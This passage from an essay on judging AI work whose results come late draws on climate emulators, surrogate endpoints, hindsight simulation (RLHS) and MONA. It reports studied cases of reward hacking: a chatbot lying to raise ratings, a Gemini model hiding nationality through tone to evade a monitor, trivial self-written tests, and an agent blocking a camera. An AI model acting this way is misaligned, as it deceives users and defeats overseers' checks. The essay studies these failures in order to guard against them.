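A related fault appeared in a climate emulator from the research institute Ai2. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that earlier versions were accurate when sea temperature and carbon dioxide were roughly in balance, but failed when a test changed one without the other. The researchers fixed this by training a new version on many combinations of the two. It needed fewer examples than either of two earlier models and was accurate in more situations, so variety seems to have mattered more than quantity.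 But the real climate has only one history, as does the housing market, so such varied combinations have to come from a simulator.

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, measured how errors grow as conditions become less familiar. They trained 336 models of clouds and other small-scale processes, each on one season in one region, then tested them on the other seasons there. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they used a ratio:

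relative error = error of a model trained on another season / error of a model trained on the tested season

A ratio of 1 would mean that the unfamiliar season caused no extra error. For every type of model the researchers tried, the ratio generally rose as the seasons became less alike. For one task, predicting radiation at the Earth's surface, they also built a simple physical model with only 38 adjustable numbers. It was the most robust to unfamiliar seasons but much less accurate than the neural networks in the season it had trained on. A developer who compared the models only on data from the familiar season would therefore have chosen a neural network, even though it was less robust.

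Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found some evidence that seasonal change is a useful stand-in for climate change. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better under a change of season also performed better when trained on data from 1979–1988 and tested on data from 2019–2025.

Results from other tests are less clear. Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, trained three emulators on data from 1850 to 2014 and tested them on later years and on simulated futures with low and high emissions. Temperature errors stayed fairly stable, and rainfall errors rose by up to 8.44%. But even on familiar data, the emulators had errors of 0.8 to 1.1, while the best systems typically reach 0.2 to 0.3. A model that is already inaccurate has less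 accuracy to lose, so the small increase is weak evidence of how better models would do.

Navarro and colleagues also point out that many emulators learn from simulations that include future scenarios, so testing them on those scenarios doesn't show how well they predict conditions they weren't trained on. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) instead tests an ocean emulator on the climate of the mid-Holocene, thousands of years ago. The emulator captured regional features of how upper-ocean temperatures responded. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the period partly because its conditions stay within the range of the training data, and conditions in a much warmer future may not.

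### Does delay block training?

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses the example of a business strategy. Whether the strategy made money is eventually a clear measure, but Carlsmith argues that training on such distant results is difficult because the wait can be long and impossible to shorten, and because examples can be scarce. He doesn't claim that such training is impossible, and he expects companies to work hard on the general problem of evaluation because so much valuable work depends on it.

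The main reply is that people complete long projects without having trained on many of them. The engineers who sent astronauts to the Moon hadn't practised on earlier Moon landings, and most founders of successful companies hadn't founded dozens before. If an AI system can plan over long periods, its owner could ask it to build a profitable company. The owner would promise to approve the result a year after the profits arrive, once accountants have looked for fraud. The owner wouldn't need to understand the strategy, because the results would eventually reveal a bad one.

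This reply is convincing about ability. A system can learn to plan, write code and negotiate from tasks with quick results, then combine these skills in a project that takes years. Early climate modellers did something similar when they projected decades of warming before any such projection had been checked against the outcome. A shortage of training data from long projects therefore doesn't show that AI systems will be bad at them.

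A promise of future approval is less convincing as an answer to the problem of outer alignment, because a reward that arrives in ten years can't change the system until then. Such a promise motivates a founder who already cares about money, but it would motivate an AI system only if developers had already used quicker judgements to train the system to care about that approval. If those judgements favoured plans that merely looked good, the system might pursue the wrong thing for ten years before anybody found out. A system that did care about the final approval would also have a reason to influence the person giving it, for instance by hiding fraud from accountants.

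The human examples also involve more feedback than they seem to. The Moon programme tested engines, flew uncrewed missions and orbited the Moon before anybody landed on it. Looking only at successful founders leaves out the people who were equally confident and failed.

The reply also holds only if people can safely wait for failure. If a company fails, its owner loses money and can try again. Carlsmith points out that people may not get a second attempt if the case for an AI system's safety has a critical flaw. For such work, an accurate result may come too late to use, so developers need something they can judge earlier, such as the steps of the work, early indicators or simulated consequences.

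## What can be judged before the results are in?

Medical researchers have long had to judge treatments before the final results arrive. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. Developers who can't wait for an AI system's results could likewise train it on an early indicator. They could also show raters a simulation of what will happen, have raters judge the steps of the work, or reward each action by how much good a person expects it to do.

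### Early indicators

Statisticians call a measurement that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict test for one. The surrogate has to "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the outcome. Once researchers know how a patient's surrogate has developed, learning which treatment the patient got must not change their estimate of the patient's chances:

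Pr(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = Pr(outcome | surrogate)

An indicator can correlate strongly with the outcome and still fail this test. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, and patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

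Invented numbers show how this can happen.

| | No drug | Drug, as predicted from the indicator | Drug, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an irregular heartbeat | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths among these patients | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Deaths among the others | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Deaths overall | 12.5% | 8% | 18% |

Patients with an irregular heartbeat die more often than the others, with or without the drug, so the correlation is real. The prediction fails because the drug also raises everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points through some other mechanism.

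According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, proposed surrogate measures in medicine usually predict how individual patients will fare, but more rarely predict the effects of treatments. Training an AI system requires the second kind, because a developer wants to know what will happen if the system acts differently, not which existing cases are likely to turn out well.

#### Combining several indicators

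A single indicator rarely carries the whole effect of a treatment. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction of the late outcome. An experiment measures how the treatment changes each indicator, and older records show how the indicators relate to the outcome. In the simplest version,

predicted effect = sum over indicators of (effect of the treatment on the indicator) × (weight of the indicator in the older records)

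Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a chance of finishing school that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.3 percentage points higher. The index predicts that smaller classes raise the share of pupils who finish school by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

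The prediction is right if the experiment compares similar groups, the whole effect on the outcome passes through the indicators, and the indicators relate to the outcome in the same way as in the older records. Random assignment makes the groups similar. But if smaller classes also make children more persistent in ways that test scores miss, the index leaves out that benefit. Researchers can't detect the omission until they have the late outcomes of the children in the experiment. Athey and colleagues show that if the indicators may miss part of the effect and the outcome can take any value, the early data are consistent with a true effect of any size.

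They tested the index on a Californian job programme from the 1980s with nine years of records. They set aside the later results of the 5,445 participants in Riverside and learned the weights from 13,725 people in three other places. Six quarters of data were enough to get close to the real nine-year effect, a rise of 6.4 percentage points in employment, and the standard error was 35% smaller. The effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who assumed it would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a cruder method used in industry, which uses the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a fixed factor, as an estimate of the long-run effect. That works only if the effects of different changes fade at about the same rate.

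The Riverside test was somewhat easy because its outcome, an average over all nine years, included the six quarters that the researchers used to predict it. Results from business are a little weaker. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compares the index with two-month results from 200 tests at Netflix. The index and the two-month results agreed on statistical significance in about 95% of tests, but most tests found no significant effect, which makes agreement easier. The two-month results supported 79% of the changes that the index would have approved, and the index would have approved 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported.

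*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training, because the researchers used the index to choose a policy. That policy brought in more revenue over 18 months than the status quo. A policy chosen for its revenue over the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement over the status quo at 18 months.

All these tests involve changes that people had designed for ordinary reasons. Training a system to raise the index would favor any action that moves the indicators, including actions that harm the outcome. A video service's recommender might learn to promote misleading titles, which draw clicks this month but lead people to cancel their subscriptions next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of this combination of rising short-term engagement and falling long-term retention. Older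 records can't show the effects of harmful actions that nobody took at the time. Developers would have to wait for late results again to learn how the indicators relate to the outcome under the new policy.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This could work for job training, where new programmes resemble old ones, but it seems less promising for an AI system that acts in ways nobody has tried.

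### Simulated consequences

Raters could also judge a late result early if a simulator can show it to them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train chatbots that give advice. Raters judge the advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens when somebody follows it.

The argument for this depends on the difference between foresight and hindsight value:

foresight value = sum over outcomes of (probability the user assigns after talking to the chatbot) × (value to the user)

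hindsight value = sum over outcomes of (probability the simulator assigns, given what the user does) × (value to the user)

In ordinary RLHF, people rate a conversation right after it ends, so the model is trained on foresight value, which is how good they expect the outcome to be. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0.

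| What the chatbot claims | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the televisions has 8K | Buys it, 95% sure that it is suitable | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value rewards the chatbot for lying, while using hindsight value rewards honesty instead. The chatbot can still affect what the customer buys, but it can't change the television's resolution, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes.

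This holds even with a fairly bad simulator. If the simulator gets the resolution wrong in a fifth of cases, the lie's average reward is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, still less than 0. The average would be above 0 only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time. But the simulator's errors have to be independent of the chatbot's claims. A simulator that based its answer on those claims would repeat the lie, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt when a language model is used as the simulator.

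#### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method in simulated shops that sold three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers then calculated the customer's true utility:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement
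- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

The chatbots were small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, the rater and the simulator, so none of the training feedback came from people. In the main version of hindsight training, the rater was told whether the purchased item met the requirement. The table shows the results for Llama 2, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

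| Training algorithm | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback made the advice only modestly useful. When the small chatbot model also served as the simulator, true utility with PPO was 0.12, so a weaker simulator still provided most of the benefit.

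The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama 3, half with each version. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
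| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The helpful and harmful chatbots got practically the same first ratings, so a test of immediate satisfaction, like the A/B test OpenAI relied on for GPT-4o, couldn't have distinguished them. However, the study was short and artificial. Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase and chose from a few fixed questions with prepared answers.

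Some evidence also suggests that the model was a reasonable substitute for human raters. In each of ten scenarios, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people which of two shops they preferred, and the model agreed with the majority every time. With so few scenarios, though, a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

#### What the simulation leaves out

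A simulation helps a rater judge only the consequences it shows. One chatbot trained on hindsight still misled a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. It recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The simulation showed only the dishwasher the customer bought, which did have adjustable racks, so the customer had no reason to complain. Lang and colleagues' raters had a similar problem with incomplete logs.

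It also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback after *N* simulated steps comes close to feedback from somebody who knows the whole future, if *N* is large. Cutting the simulation off can change the comparison between two policies by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the discount factor, the weight that each step's reward has compared with the step before. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0.9, stopping after 50 steps leaves out at most 0.05 of a possible total of 10. With *γ* at 0.99, it can leave out 60 of a possible 100. People who care about distant results therefore need long simulations, in which small errors have more time to build up.

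In the shopping experiment, simulating the outcome mostly meant looking up a feature in a list, and nobody has such a list for a ten-year business plan. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complex processes with many stages. A simulator can also contain its makers' mistakes. One based on what bankers believed in 2005 would probably have shown mortgage securities paying out for decades, and seeing this would have made raters more confident in the wrong advice.

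### Judging the steps

Raters can judge how a system went about a task without seeing the outcome. This is process-based evaluation, unlike outcome-based evaluation, which scores only the result.

Suppose somebody buys four boxes of six eggs and breaks four eggs. A system that adds 4 and 6 and then doubles the sum gets 20, the correct number of unbroken eggs. An outcome-based score rewards this answer, but a rater who reads the steps won't. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) distinguish final-answer error from trace error, which means errors in the steps. They found that feedback on final answers produced correct answers with few labels, and that feedback on the steps, or some approximation of it, helped to get the steps right as well.

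They recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process-based feedback for most other tasks. By this rule, work whose results come late calls for process-based evaluation. Lightman and colleagues studied feedback on individual steps further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023).

Developers have trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, largely on automatic checks of their results. Some developers also don't show graders a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons instead of changing them.

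An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how written steps can conceal the real basis for a decision. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In the training data, nationality always matched the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

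With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor but made more "correct" decisions than should have been possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model called her debt-to-income ratio very low when the researchers presented her as Welsh, but when they presented her as English, it wrote that her income left "very little disposable income" and needed careful consideration.

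The penalty may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality only through its tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. So the experiment shows that rewarding the final decision can teach a model to hide its reasons in steps that look acceptable, but it's weaker evidence that monitoring causes this.

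Process-based evaluation also fails when raters approve a bad step or reject a good one they don't understand. Some later methods avoid human judgement by scoring each step by the results it leads to. This saves raters' time, but it isn't possible when the results are years away.

### Approving actions on a forecast of their effects

In the loan experiment, the monitor judged the rewritten application, but training also rewarded the rewrite for the decision that followed. This gave the model a reason to prepare in the first step for something it would exploit in the second. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes the incentive by training each action only on its own reward:

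ordinary reinforcement learning: value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: value of an action = reward now + approval

The approval is the approver's forecast of how much an action will help, made without seeing what the action leads to. The training is myopic because later rewards don't affect it, but the approver can look far ahead. A system trained this way can still carry out a long plan if each action seems useful to the approver when the system takes it.

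In another experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1 for correctness, but the program scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. The model would then score higher overall by writing trivial tests.

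| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Value of writing them under ordinary training | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Value of writing them under MONA | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA is indifferent, so the model has no reason to start writing them.

In the real experiment, the model given ordinary training learned to write simple tests and programs that passed them, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones, although the same judge scored both versions in the same way. The model, Gemini, could already program well, so the researchers had first told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they say probably affected how it learned.

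In the loan experiment, MONA did about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected its performance. In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box and finished. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent had to consider more of its later rewards to perform well, which made it more likely to block the camera.

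#### The cost in performance

A system trained with MONA will usually collect less measured reward than an ordinary one, since it isn't trained to maximize it. Some of the lost reward would have come from exploits, and some from good strategies that the approver doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would find AlphaGo's move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because its benefits surprised even experts. Human evaluation would then lose one of its advantages over imitation. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose faults people could probably still detect and correct.

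MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. For example, a chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply, and a program can contain the expected answers to its tests. MONA still rewards the system for persuading the approver that an action is a good idea, so developers have to choose steps small enough for the approver to judge.

#### Forecast or hindsight?

Farquhar and colleagues object to the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues propose, because it can bring back multi-step exploits. They tested a version of MONA in which a separate, unchanging model read the rewritten loan application and made the decision. The approval used to train the system depended on how that decision turned out. The system soon learned to hint at nationality again, this time to influence the other model.

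This is consistent with the shopping results because the two systems could influence different things. The chatbot could mislead the customer about a television but couldn't change the television's features. In the loan experiment, the system's words could influence the decision that was being scored, and the score rewarded discrimination. Judging in hindsight is therefore safer when people can recognise a bad outcome once they see it, while approval in advance is safer when they might be fooled by an outcome that looks good, provided their forecasts are reasonably accurate.

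Developers can get better forecasts, for instance from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But a market would also reward traders for predicting that an exploit will succeed. In the loan experiment, traders might spot the hints about nationality and correctly expect a high score, and the system would then get approval for hinting. Asking more experts doesn't help if nearly all of them are wrong, as bankers were in 2005.

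### The forecast for Madrid

The table applies the four substitutes to a prediction of Madrid's average temperature for 2041 to 2070.

| Substitute | What people could judge now or soon | When it would mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Early indicator | How well the system predicts the next ten years | The early years don't reveal an error that grows later |
| Simulated consequences | How the prediction compares with a climate model's simulation of 2041 to 2070 | The climate model is wrong, especially if the system learned from it |
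| Judging the steps | The assumed emissions, the forcing and the response to it | Raters accept a bad assumption, or the written steps didn't produce the prediction |
| Approval in advance | Whether climate scientists expect each modelling choice to make the prediction more accurate | The scientists' expectations are wrong, or the best choice looks like a mistake |

Only the early indicator adds new measurements, and it may add little. The two invented climate models, for example, matched the same past but differed by 1.5°C in the future. If greenhouse forcing rises from 3 to 3.5 units and aerosol cooling stays the same, they differ by only 0.25°C, which natural variation could easily hide in a single city. The other three substitutes rely on what people already know about the climate, so a mistake that most climate scientists share could make all three wrong at once.
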